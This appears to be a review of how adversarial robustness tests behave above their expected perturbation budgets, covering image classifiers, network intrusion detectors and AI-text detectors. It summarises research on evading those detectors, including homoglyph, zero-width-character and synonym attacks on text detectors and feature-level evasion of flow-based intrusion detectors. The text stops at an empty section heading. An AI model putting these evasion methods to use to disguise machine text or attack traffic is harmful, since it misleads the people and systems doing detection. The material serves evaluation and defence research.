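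They ran a pool of minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest distance any attack found for each image. These distances form the worst-case curve for that pool, which they call the attack frontier. Running the whole pool took a lot of computation, so they selected combinations of attacks that needed less and still came close to the frontier. Even with 12,000 queries per image, the combination for L∞ did slightly worse than AutoAttack on 17 of the 30 classifiers at the standard budget. All the attacks in the pool also rely on gradients, so a classifier with gradient masking would look more robust than it is.

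Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the classifiers at ten budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places in the ranking over the tested range. Under L∞, all 10 ImageNet classifiers moved at least two places.

These numbers are less dramatic than they seem. The paper's introduction attributes the changes to budgets beyond the standard one, but the results section counts them over the whole range, including smaller budgets. Also, 11 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers had accuracies between 62% and 71% at the standard L2 budget, so a change of a few points can move one of them several places in the ranking. With 1,000 images, sampling error alone is about 3 points either way.

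Crossings past the standard budget matter most for an above-budget test. For L∞, Scionis and colleagues report only one. On ImageNet, the classifier labelled I3 was about 9 points ahead of I1 at the standard budget of 4/255, but I1 was ahead at larger budgets. There may be others. I3 also led a classifier labelled I4 at the standard budget, by 54.1% to 51.3%, but I4 had the larger area under its whole curve, so it must have been ahead at some other budgets, probably larger ones. Still, the paper gives little reason to think that big reversals beyond the budget are common for L∞.

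All of this evidence on rankings comes from image classifiers, not detectors. The classifiers choose among 10 or 1,000 classes and have no threshold or false-positive rate, and many were trained on attacked images with the same standard budget. The results show that crossings happen in practice, which is reason enough to test for them, but we can't infer from them how often two spam filters or malware detectors will cross at a 1% false-positive rate.

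### What a single area score hides

Scionis and colleagues wanted a ranking that didn't depend on choosing a budget. For each image, they took the largest distance that any of the classifiers withstood, which gives an imaginary classifier as good as the best one on every image. They call its curve the defence frontier. A classifier's Defense Optimality Index, or DOI, is

DOI = (area under the classifier's curve) / (area under the defence frontier).

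Both areas extend to the level where the defence frontier reaches zero. An index of 100% would mean that the classifier matched the best one on every image.

The index depends on which classifiers are in the comparison. If a new classifier is much better on some images, the frontier rises and the other classifiers' indexes fall, although their order stays the same. To keep scores comparable, Scionis and colleagues published a fixed reference pool.

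The index still depends on a choice of budget, because the upper limit of the area is a choice. Here the limit depends on the single hardest image for the most robust classifier. It may be far above any perturbation level that matters to a user or that leaves the images' labels unchanged.

Two CIFAR-10 classifiers, C9 and C19, show the effect. At the standard L2 budget, C19 classified 70.3% of the attacked images correctly and C9 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger budget, and C9 has the slightly higher index, 60.4% to 59.5%. Anyone who expected attackers to stay near the standard budget but chose by the index would have lost about 11 points of accuracy on attacked images. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge the problem by advising practitioners to consider where along the curve robustness matters most.

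This follows from how the area is calculated. If input i first evades the detector at distance rᵢ, the normalised area up to E is the average of min(rᵢ, E)/E. The five spam emails from the previous section needed changes of 0, 4, 9, 15 and 30 words. The area under the whole curve is their average, 11.6 words, and the last email accounts for more than half of it. If that email had needed 300 words, the area would have grown to 65.6 words, but detection at a budget of 10 words would still have been 40%.

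The DOI is therefore a ratio of average distances, so Biggio and Roli's objection to averaging the smallest successful changes applies to it. A few inputs that are extremely hard to disguise can offset many easy ones. Capping the distances at E limits this effect, which is a good reason to choose E carefully and state it.

The normalised area can hide a failure even when its limit is sensible. With a limit of 15% of words, filter A has a normalised area of 92.5% and filter B has 91.1%. But at a perturbation of 15%, A detects only 77% of the spam, which is below the floor, while B detects 87.5%. A's lead at small perturbations outweighs its sharp drop at larger ones, so A keeps the larger area until the limit reaches about 16.6%.

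Normalised area also assumes that attackers' limits are spread evenly between 0 and E, because it equals the average detection against such attackers. Few evaluators would choose that assumption. With E at 40% of words, three quarters of the weight falls above the expected budget of 10%. An evaluator who knows more about what attackers do can choose the weights directly. If some attackers change 10% of the words and the rest change 20%, detector A catches more spam overall as long as fewer than about 14% of attackers change 20%.

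Without such an estimate, it is safer to report one area for the levels inside the budget and another for the levels just above it. From 0 to 10% of words, A averages 96.0% and B 92.3%. From 10% to 20%, A averages 77.0% and B 87.5%.

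## A worked case from network intrusion detection

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested four network intrusion detectors at four perturbation levels. He considered three of them realistic and called the highest a stress test, which he left out of his main robustness score. He also measured how well the same detectors caught kinds of attack missing from their training data, so the effect of a larger perturbation can be compared with that of a new kind of attack.

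### The detectors and their data

Many intrusion detectors work on flows. A flow is a record that summarises one connection between two computers, with features such as the number of packets sent in each direction, their sizes and the time between them. Zaro took his flows from CIC-IDS2017, a popular public collection of normal and attack traffic recorded over five days. Its original release has many faults, and the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, wrongly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and labelling problems among those that users reported.

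Zaro therefore used a corrected release. He removed addresses, ports and timestamps, which could reveal a flow's label, and discarded 384,774 flows, nearly all of them exact duplicates. This left about 1.7 million flows with 82 features each. The attacks belong to six families: floods of traffic from one source (DoS) or many sources (DDoS), port scans, password guessing, botnet traffic and attacks on websites. Each test set contained 5,000 DoS flows and 5,000 DDoS flows, but only 221 botnet flows and 32 web attacks.

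Two of the detectors, Random Forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. The other two are small neural networks, a convolutional network (1D-CNN) and a transformer for tabular data (FT-Transformer). Zaro set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a separate set of benign flows. He repeated everything with five random seeds, which changed the training and test flows and the models' starting points. All four detectors had a nominal detection rate of at least 99.9%.

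### What the budgets allow

Zaro assumed that an attacker controls what the attacking computer sends and when, but not how the victim answers. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, such as the number and size of the packets sent. The other 40 stayed fixed, including the size of the victim's replies and the counts of TCP flags (markers that open, close and manage a connection).

The budget ε limited the change to each of the 42 features separately, and the attacker could change all of them at once. Zaro tested levels of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on a standardised logarithmic scale. For a feature with value x, a change of ε multiplies (1 + |x|) by

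exp(ε · σ),

where σ is the feature's standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. Across the 42 features, the median factor is 1.18 at a budget of 0.05, 1.9 at 0.2 and 5.0 at 0.5.

Suppose the attacker sends 9 packets in an attack flow and this feature has the median factor. At 0.2, she can raise one plus the packet count from 10 to 19, which means sending 18 packets, or lower it to about 5.3, which means sending 4 after rounding. At 0.5, she can send from 1 to 49 packets.

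Zaro thought an attacker could plausibly double a typical feature, so the expected budget is 0.2, which allows a feature to grow by a factor of about 1.9. The stress level of 0.5 is 2.5 times as large, but because the scale is logarithmic, it allows a factor of 1.9^2.5, or about 5. A budget margin of 2.5 therefore allows a much bigger change in traffic than it would for a filter whose budget counts words.

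The factor also varies widely around the medians. For a quarter of the features, it is at least 2.8 at the expected budget and at least 13 at the stress level. An evaluator could avoid this variation by giving each feature its own limit, as Blakely did for each channel.

### Results within and above the expected budget

Zaro tested the neural networks with random changes, transferred attacks, white-box attacks and a black-box search called SimBA, which uses only the detector's score. SimBA goes through the 42 features in random order, tries moving each one up or down by the full ε, and keeps any change that lowers the score.

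| Detection under attack | 1D-CNN, 0.2 | 1D-CNN, 0.5 | FT-Transformer, 0.2 | FT-Transformer, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 99.9% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Transferred PGD | 99.7% | 75.8% | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| White-box PGD | 97.0% | 22.0% | 98.7% | 82.4% |
| Black-box search | 90.9% | 18.7% | 94.6% | 66.7% |

The two networks are less than 4 points apart at the expected budget of 0.2, a difference that could easily be chance, but they are 48 points apart at 0.5. An evaluator who stopped at 0.2 would have had little reason to prefer either network and would not have known that the 1D-CNN would miss four fifths of the attacks if attackers exceeded that budget.

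Both networks fall below the 80% detection floor somewhere between levels of 0.2 and 0.5, so their budget margins are between 1 and 2.5. Zaro tested nothing in between. Testing levels of 0.3 and 0.4, which correspond to typical factors of about 2.6 and 3.6, would have shown whether the 1D-CNN fails just past the expected budget or only near the stress level.

The choice of attack mattered as much as the perturbation level. Random changes barely affected either network even at 0.5, so the size of the change alone didn't cause the collapse. Testing with only the transferred attack would have made the FT-Transformer look almost unaffected at 0.5, where it scored about 31 points higher than under the black-box search.

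The black-box search also did more damage than the white-box attack, which may have been because the white-box attack took only ten steps and was tested on a different mix of traffic. Zaro ran the white-box attack on all 14,642 attack flows in each test set, 68% of them floods, and the slower black-box search on 2,253 flows, 44% of them floods. The networks were weakest on botnet traffic and web attacks, which made up 11% of the smaller sample and less than 2% of the larger one. A stronger black-box result can also be a sign of gradient masking, but these explanations are simpler.

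The mix of families also affects the headline figures. Zaro took the lowest detection rate for each family at budgets up to 0.2 and weighted the six families equally, which gave 84.7% for the 1D-CNN and 88.4% for the FT-Transformer. His worst-case scores are also the minimum over whole attacks, so combining the attacks flow by flow could lower them further.

Testing on later traffic lowered the 1D-CNN's score more. In the main experiment, nearly identical flows from one attack session could be in both the training and test data. Zaro repeated the test for three detectors, training on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and testing on the latest 30%. The 1D-CNN's worst-case detection at the expected budget fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, even though the later benign traffic produced more false positives than intended, at 1.6%. This left the network barely above an 80% floor before any increase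 in the budget. Random Forest and XGBoost still detected at least 98.2%.

### The exact search on the tree ensembles

In the main experiment, the black-box search left Random Forest at 99.8% and XGBoost at 99.3% even at a perturbation budget of 0.5. A curve this flat can also mean that the attack is stuck. Zaro had reason to suspect this because a tree's score jumps at certain feature values, so a search that tries only the two ends of the allowed range can miss a useful value in between.

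He wrote a second search that read these jump points from the trees and tried values on either side. Detection at 0.5 was still 99.3% for Random Forest and 99.2% for XGBoost. But this search changed one feature at a time, so it could have missed an evasion that requires changing several features together.

To rule that out, Zaro used a method from *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015). A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a flow lasted less than two seconds, and the results lead to one leaf, an endpoint with a fixed value. The detector's score depends only on which leaf each tree reaches. The method turns the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has a true-or-false variable for every test and a variable for every leaf, with constraints that make each tree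 use exactly one leaf and keep the test results consistent across trees.

A solver then looks for a combination of answers that the attacker could produce within her budget and that would put the score below the threshold. If it proves that none exists, the detector will catch that flow whatever the attacker does within her budget. Zaro ran this search on up to 200 flows per family for each seed.

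| | Random Forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at 0.2 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Detection at 0.5 | 98.8% to 99.3% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

The lower figures count only flows with a proof, and the upper figures add 49 undecided cases, in which the solver ran out of time or returned a change that didn't fool the real detector. The solver found 55 working evasions in roughly 20,000 searches. Even if every undecided case were an evasion, both detectors would have a budget margin of more than 2.5 for any floor up to 98%.

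The search that used the jump points left XGBoost at 99.7% at 0.2, but the exact search found that no evasion was possible for 100.0% of flows. These results can't both be true for the same flows under the same restrictions, so the two searches probably used slightly different flows or restrictions. The difference is only about three flows in a thousand and doesn't affect the conclusion.

### Why the trees held up

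Zaro suggests that many of the trees' splits depend on replies and TCP flags, which his attacker couldn't change, but he didn't verify this. Rerunning the exact search with the attacker allowed to change those features would test this directly.

*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) analysed which features led LightGBM, another tree ensemble, to flag one attack flow from CIC-IDS2017 with great confidence. The variation in the victim's reply sizes contributed most, followed by a measure of the mix of TCP flags and by the initial window sizes (how much data each side will accept at first). Zaro's attacker couldn't change any of these. This makes his explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the analysis covers only one flow and a different model.

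Tree ensembles have done much worse when attackers could change everything. Rajhans and Khawarev let their attacks alter all the features in three network datasets, without checking that the results were possible. On one of them, UNSW-NB15, Random Forest's accuracy fell from 96.4% to nearly zero once the changes exceeded 0.167 standard deviations. (Their scale isn't logarithmic, so this number can't be compared directly with Zaro's budgets.)

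Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. Attacks transferred from a convolutional network cut Random Forest's accuracy from 99.98% to about 27% at a budget of only 0.01 standard deviations. The convolutional network kept 95.5% accuracy under direct attack, and Raj and colleagues recommend that type of model for computer networks where operators expect evasion.

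Raj and colleagues' features included flow identifiers, port numbers and timestamps. A tree can learn to label everything within a certain few minutes as a port scan, so a tiny change to the timestamp can change its answer. That may explain much of the collapse, although Raj and colleagues attribute it to the sharp thresholds that all trees use. Zaro's trees also have sharp thresholds, but they barely lost any detection. Whether trees or neural networks are more robust therefore seems to depend heavily on which features the detector uses and which the attacker can change.

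### Flows that could not exist

Many features of a flow follow from others. If a flow carries 10,000 bytes in 2 seconds, its rate must be 5,000 bytes per second. An attack that doubles the duration but leaves the byte count and rate unchanged produces a flow that can't exist.

Zaro checked eight such identities, all of which held for every unaltered test flow. On average, between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke a given identity involving a feature the attack had changed, depending on the attack and the budget. Even at 0.05, the smallest budget, the figure was between 74% and 81%. Invalid inputs were therefore common well within the expected budget, so discarding the highest level wouldn't have solved the problem.

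He then reran most of the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step. In the example, this would change the rate to 2,500 bytes per second.

| | 1D-CNN, original | 1D-CNN, repaired | FT-Transformer, original | FT-Transformer, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case up to 0.2 | 90.9% | 94.3% | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Black-box search at 0.5 | 18.7% | 20.7% | 66.7% | 65.6% |

The repairs changed little at the stress level of 0.5, and the tree ensembles stayed above 99%. None of the differences was statistically significant. With five seeds, that is weak evidence that the repairs had no effect, but they clearly didn't restore the 1D-CNN.

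The repaired flows satisfy the eight identities, but as Zaro acknowledges, there may still be no sequence of packets that would produce them. The identities also don't establish that the attack would still work. At 0.5, an attacker can cut a typical packet count to a fifth, and a flood with a fifth of the packets may no longer overwhelm its target. Some of the misses at the stress level could therefore be harmless traffic. Generating real traffic and checking its effect on a test server would answer both questions.

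### Attacks missing from training

Zaro first planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, which are hard to collect because nobody has seen them yet. He included real attack families that the detectors hadn't trained on only to check that the substitute was realistic. The substitute wasn't realistic, and he made the mismatch the subject of the paper.

For this test he removed one family at a time from the training data, retrained every detector on the other five, and measured how much of the removed family it detected at the same 1% false-positive rate. For comparison, the last two rows show how well the detectors detected altered attacks from families they had trained on.

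| | Random Forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS missing from training | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS missing | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scans missing | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing missing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet missing | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks missing | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
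| **Average of the six** | **76.2%** | **40.2%** | **25.8%** | **22.8%** |
| Known attacks, worst case at 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Known attacks, worst case found at 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

XGBoost is the clearest example. When trained on port scans, it provably withstands very large changes to them, but when trained without any, it catches only about one in ten. A perturbed port scan starts from a flow like those in the training data and keeps 40 of its features, while an unfamiliar one can differ from the training attacks in any feature.

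Zaro concludes that robustness scores overstate detection of new families by 24 to 72 points. That conclusion depends partly on his decision to exclude the stress level of 0.5. With it included, the 1D-CNN's robustness score would be 18.7%, below its 25.8% on new families. Raising the budget can lower a robustness score to almost any value, so a match between the two scores may be a coincidence.

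The detectors' ranking at the stress level doesn't match their ranking on new attacks either. The FT-Transformer beats the 1D-CNN by 48 points at 0.5 but catches slightly fewer new attacks. The two tree ensembles are almost tied at 0.5, although Random Forest catches nearly twice as many new attacks as XGBoost. At the expected budget, the trees do better on average than the neural networks in both kinds of test, but four detectors are too few to tell whether this holds more widely.

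Blending known attacks was no better as a substitute. Zaro mixed the features of flows from two attack families, and the detectors caught between 70.6% and 94.8% of the hybrids.

Detection of a new family could also depend on which flows were in the training sample. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unfamiliar botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. Random Forest caught more than 80% of unfamiliar port scans with two seeds and about a quarter with the other three. The averages for single families are therefore rough, especially for the two small ones. But with every seed, every detector's robustness up to 0.2 was higher than its average detection of new families.

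Zaro tested two detectors that learn only what normal traffic looks like, and at the same false-positive rate they caught on average 10.5% and 4.6% of the attacks. Such detectors might seem better suited to new attacks, but normal traffic includes plenty of odd but harmless connections, and an attack has to look stranger than 99% of benign flows to set off an alarm.

### Larger changes and different attacks

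*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) describes an attacker by the set N(x) of inputs the attacker can produce from an input x. It calls an attacker unforeseen if this set contains every input the designer assumed, plus others. Raising the stress level fits this definition, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can make every change allowed at 0.2. For the same reason, the true robustness curve can't rise as the budget grows.

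A new attack family changes the starting input x, so no such rule applies to it. The 1D-CNN detected every DDoS flow but no password guessing when each attack was absent from its training data. An attacker who could control the victim's replies would have a larger set of possible flows. Raising ε on the original 42 features would not include the additional flows, because the replies stay fixed at every ε.

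Image researchers have found similar gaps. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, found that defences gave little protection against types of perturbation missing from their training. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, found that models that withstood AutoAttack could fail against a much simpler attack if its perturbation was slightly transformed before being added to the image.

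*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) is closer to Zaro's comparison. It found that robustness to artificial changes was at most a weak guide to performance on new, unaltered photographs from other sources. Training on more varied data was the only method that helped with several of these natural shifts.

### How far the finding extends

Zaro repeated the main comparison on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a later dataset made in a similar way, with three of the detectors and three seeds. Average detection of missing families was 83.3% for Random Forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the 1D-CNN, while worst-case detection at the expected budget was at least 96.3% for all three. The gap remained, but for XGBoost it was less than half as large as in the first dataset. XGBoost caught 4% of unfamiliar password guessing in the first dataset and all of it in the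 second.

Results on other data are more encouraging for some attacks. In *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) held out each of nine attack classes in UNSW-NB15 in turn. A Random Forest detected, on average, 81% of attacks in the held-out class, but only 15% of Fuzzers, attacks that send a system large amounts of random input. When Sarhan and colleagues summarised the same traffic with different features, detection of Fuzzers rose to 51%, while detection of another class, Exploits, fell from 94% to 59%. How much an attack differs from the training data evidently depends on the features as well as the attack.

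They attribute the misses to how far a class's features lie from those of the training attacks. This explanation fits Fuzzers but can't be complete, because Generic was by far the most distant class and their neural network still caught 96% of it.

*VX-One* (2026) also found a difference between datasets. Its detector separated all nine unseen families in UNSW-NB15 from normal traffic with an AUC of at least 0.85, but failed on the CIC data. The paper calls the failure structural because the detector evaluates each flow separately. But an AUC of 0.85 doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch many attacks. In Zaro's experiment, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.949 for unfamiliar port scans but caught only 10% of them at a 1% false-positive rate.

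On CIC-IDS2017 itself, *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* reports even worse results than Zaro. Its Random Forest and LightGBM models caught none of 159 flows from two attack families missing from training, 157 of them botnet traffic, whereas Zaro's Random Forest caught 94% of unfamiliar botnet flows. The threshold may explain part of the difference, since the Random Forest that caught none flagged only about 0.1% of normal traffic. But with conventional features, that model also ranked the new attacks slightly worse than chance, so a lower threshold alone would probably not have closed the gap.

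Research on detecting new attacks supports the same conclusion. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, developed a training method that raised AUC by 0.061 on unfamiliar attack classes and by less than 0.0001 on known ones. Scores on known attacks are already close to the maximum, so benchmarks that use those attacks would barely show this kind of improvement.

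Zaro's study leaves several questions open. He tested no detector trained to resist perturbations, and he describes his models as moderate in size. He attacked the neural networks with searches that couldn't prove they had found the worst case, so the networks' true worst-case performance may be lower. His black-box attacker also had exact scores and unlimited queries, which most real attackers don't have.

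An attack family left out of the training data is also only a stand-in for a truly new attack. A zero-day attack exploits a vulnerability that defenders don't yet know about, and *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) argues that many detectors advertised as catching such attacks actually detect unusual behaviour. A zero-day attack could produce ordinary-looking traffic, and a familiar attack could look unusual on a different network. Some benchmarks set an easier test than Zaro's. *Jev-IDS* (2026), for example, counts an attack as novel if its specific type is missing from the training data, even when the detector has trained on other attacks in the same broad category. Zaro removed whole families, which is stricter, but port scans and password guessing are still old techniques, recorded on a network whose normal traffic the detectors had already trained on.

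## What rising perturbation rates show about AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Someone passing off machine-written text as their own mainly has to keep it readable, so they can change anything from one letter to every sentence. Researchers can therefore test detectors at many perturbation levels, but the resulting curves are harder to interpret than they look.

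### How the detectors score text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Likelihood-based detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text's tokens are. A common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ)),

where N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gives token i after processing the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of a machine. Binoculars, a widely used detector, divides the perplexity by a second measure that involves another, similar model. Fast-DetectGPT compares each token with the alternatives the model could have chosen.

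Trained classifiers learn from texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. Many start from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that converts a text into a list of numbers, and add a final layer that turns those numbers into a score.

Both kinds of detector depend on the tokens, which an invisible change to the text may alter completely. A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but is encoded differently, such as the Cyrillic and Latin versions of "a". Words that mix alphabets are rare, so the tokenizer usually splits them into several unusual tokens. In an example from *SilverSpeak*, by Creo and Pudasaini (2024), replacing 10% of the characters changed the tokens 70% of the time.

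The fragments are also improbable, which raises the perplexity. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 1/10, and two of them each break into three fragments with probabilities of 1/1,000. The perplexity rises from 10 to about 72, and the detector scores the sentence as far more human. Trained classifiers fail differently. Creo and Pudasaini examined one based on RoBERTa and found that altered human and machine texts were mixed together, well away from the two groups the classifier had learned to separate.

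### *Stumbling Blocks*

*Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic test of this kind, covering eight detectors and 12 attacks in four groups. Editing attacks add typos, homoglyphs or invisible formatting characters to a finished text. Paraphrasing attacks reword it, replacing anything from single words to whole passages. Prompting attacks change the instructions to the language model, and co-generating attacks disturb the text while the model is writing it, then undo the disturbance afterwards. The simulated attacker knew nothing about the detector, so none of these attacks was adaptive.

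Wang and colleagues defined the budget by an attack's effect on the text. For edits, they counted changed characters. For paraphrases, they used BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts. The other two groups of attacks produce new text instead of altering existing text, so they measured its quality. This approach is sensible because loss of meaning or quality limits most attackers. But it puts the groups on different scales, so a budget of five typos can't be converted into a quality level for a newly generated article.

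Performance fell by 35% on average across all detectors and attacks. Changing about two to six characters in a text of around 120 tokens made most detectors perform worse than chance. For the same loss of meaning, replacing single words reduced performance more than paraphrasing whole sentences did.

The AUC of some likelihood-based detectors fell almost to zero. At zero, a detector scores every altered machine text as more human-like than every human text, so it separates the two groups perfectly but in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues altered only the machine-written texts, so the detectors may largely have been separating altered text from unaltered text.

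The overall ranking is based on each detector's average AUC across the budget levels, as a percentage of its AUC without an attack. A classifier trained for the study kept 87% by this measure, from a respectable starting AUC of 0.92. But at a 5% false-positive rate it caught only 5.4% of machine texts before any were altered, which is too few to be useful at that rate even if attacks had no effect.

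Watermarking came first in the ranking. A watermarking language model slightly favours certain tokens as it writes, and the detector counts them. Its AUC stayed above 99% of the original under editing attacks, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the small share of tokens that the edits changed. Creo and Pudasaini tested a watermark at higher rates. With 5% of characters replaced, the correlation between the detector's predictions and the true labels was 0.18, and at 10% it was about zero. The two studies used different versions of the watermark, so the rate may not explain the whole difference, but a detector that withstands a few edits can fail when a modest percentage of characters is replaced.

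### A plateau at 41%

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) replaced characters with homoglyphs at five rates and ran the resulting texts through a RoBERTa classifier. They counted a machine-written text as evading detection if it scored below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Characters replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
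| Texts that evaded detection | 0% | 13% | 32% | 40% | 41% | 41% |
| Mean score | 0.981 | 0.868 | 0.682 | 0.600 | 0.590 | 0.584 |

A test that stopped at 10% would have given a very different impression, because a straight line through the results at 5% and 10% reaches 70% evasion at a perturbation rate of 20%, and 100% before a rate of 30%. The result at 20% suggests that evasion has stopped rising, but the result at 30% is needed to confirm this.

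The attack still had characters left to replace at the 20% rate, since the average number of replacements per text rose from 60 at that rate to 89 at the 30% rate. It probably left some words unaltered at both rates. If the replacements fall at random, about a third of five-letter words are intact at 20%, and about a sixth at 30%.

The plateau could mean that 59% of the texts contain evidence that homoglyphs can't hide, or that the detector flags those texts for reasons that have little to do with who wrote them. At the same threshold, it flagged 76.3% of unaltered human-written research abstracts, a higher rate than for altered machine text, although the comparison is rough because the human texts were all formal writing. Creanga and Dinu conclude that the detector responds to statistical complexity and tends to misclassify formal writing as machine-written.

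The mean scores almost exactly match the share of texts still detected, such as 0.590 and 59% at the 20% rate. This would happen if nearly every text scored close to 0 or 1. Human texts' scores had the same pattern, so moving the threshold around the middle of the scale would probably change very little. Creanga and Dinu tried a threshold of 0.9999, which removed the false positives. They report that the homoglyph attack then succeeded 97% of the time, but at that threshold the detector already missed almost 99% of unaltered machine text, so the attack had few detections left to prevent.

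The paper doesn't report how many texts were used in the series. If it was 100, the 41% would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. A larger sample would probably still show the flattening, but the level might be different. The paper also doesn't describe a search for the most damaging characters, so a stronger attack could get more texts past the detector.

### Altering the human text as well

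Most tests of AI-text detectors alter only the machine-written text and compare it with untouched human writing. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a testing platform, does this deliberately, describing it as common practice and a way to keep the comparison clean. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, altered both. They applied the same 11 attacks to each of 720 machine-written and 1,440 human-written documents and scored everything with nine detectors. They used half of the unaltered human documents to set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of them, then confirmed that the rate was about the same on the other half.

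One attack inserts zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen, at every possible position in the text. The table shows four of the detectors. "LogLik" is a simple likelihood-based detector, and RADAR is a trained classifier.

| | Machine text flagged, unaltered | Machine text flagged, altered | Human text flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogLik | 21% | 95% | 98% |
| Binoculars | 74% | 80% | 62% |
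| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 6% | 2% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% |

Going by machine text alone, the attack turns LogLik from a poor detector into an excellent one. In fact the detector is flagging nearly everything. Its AUC rises from 0.75 to almost 1.00 if only the machine text is altered, and falls to 0.58 if both are. (The effect is the opposite of the homoglyph example, where perplexity rose. The likely reason is that the same invisible character keeps recurring, which a language model soon learns to predict.)

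AUC rose under attack in 22 of the 99 combinations of detector and attack when Shill and Nandi altered only the machine text. When they altered the human text too, none improved significantly and 39 became significantly worse. Fast-DetectGPT separated unaltered texts slightly better with a larger language model, but it flagged 99.9% of the human documents containing zero-width characters, compared with 2% with the smaller model.

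Hardly any honest writer puts an invisible character after every letter, so the 98% figure doesn't predict how many people LogLik would wrongly accuse. Paraphrasing software is a more realistic case. After it reworded the human documents, Binoculars flagged 14% of them and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. But the software changed 96% of the word positions, and some evaluators would no longer call the result human writing. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) points out that templates and length requirements also shape what people write, without any intention to deceive, and that tests that treat every change as an attack made after writing don't account for this.

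The usual test alters only machine text and measures how many of the altered texts get past a detector at a fixed threshold. Altering human text wouldn't change that number, but evaluators need a second curve, showing false positives on altered human text, to tell whether a high detection rate comes from recognizing machine text or from flagging any altered text.

Short documents can also make a detector seem better than it is. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, RADAR's detection rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) reports that its own detector had false-positive rates of 64% to 71% on documents under 500 characters in two of three tests.

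### Cleaning the input

A program can undo many character changes before the detector scores the text. Shill and Nandi deleted zero-width characters, replaced homoglyphs with the letters they imitate, and collapsed repeated spaces. With the thresholds unchanged, this cleanup restored all nine detectors to almost their original detection rates after the zero-width attack, and LogLik's false-positive rate fell from 98% to 1%. After the homoglyph attack, detection returned to between 86% and 104% of its original level.

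The perturbation rate hardly matters if a cleaning program reverses nearly all the character replacements. If the program reverses a share r of them, an attack at rate ε leaves a rate of ε(1 − r) in the text. Shill and Nandi's table of 47 look-alike characters reversed 99.3% of the replacements in their main data, so replacing every possible character would leave a rate of 0.7%. But they had matched the table to the attack used in that data. On a second dataset it reversed only 61.8%, which would reduce a 30% rate to about 11%. That is high enough for a third of texts to evade Creanga and Dinu's classifier.

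A bigger table of look-alikes isn't necessarily better. The full Unicode list, with 1,861 entries, reversed 98% of the replacements in the second dataset. But it also changed 15% of the unaltered documents in the first, compared with 3% for the short table, and raised false positives for four of the nine detectors. The wrong kind of cleaning can also be useless. When Creanga and Dinu tried NFKC, a standard procedure for unifying different encodings of the same character, evasion stayed at 41% because NFKC doesn't convert letters between alphabets. A table of look-alikes lowered it to 2%.

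Once the cleaning is in place, an adaptive attack has to include changes that the table doesn't cover.

None of this undoes rewording, because a synonym is an ordinary word and the program has nothing to correct. Shill and Nandi's synonym attack replaced about 21% of the words and preserved meaning better than paraphrasing. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 30% and Fast-DetectGPT's from 69% to 22%. Machine text consists largely of highly probable words, so swapping some for less probable ones makes it look more human. The trained classifiers' detection rates fell less, from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%, but they had caught few texts to begin with. False positives on the altered human texts stayed at about 1% or below, so the attack didn't make the detectors flag more human writing.

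### One rate per attack in RAID

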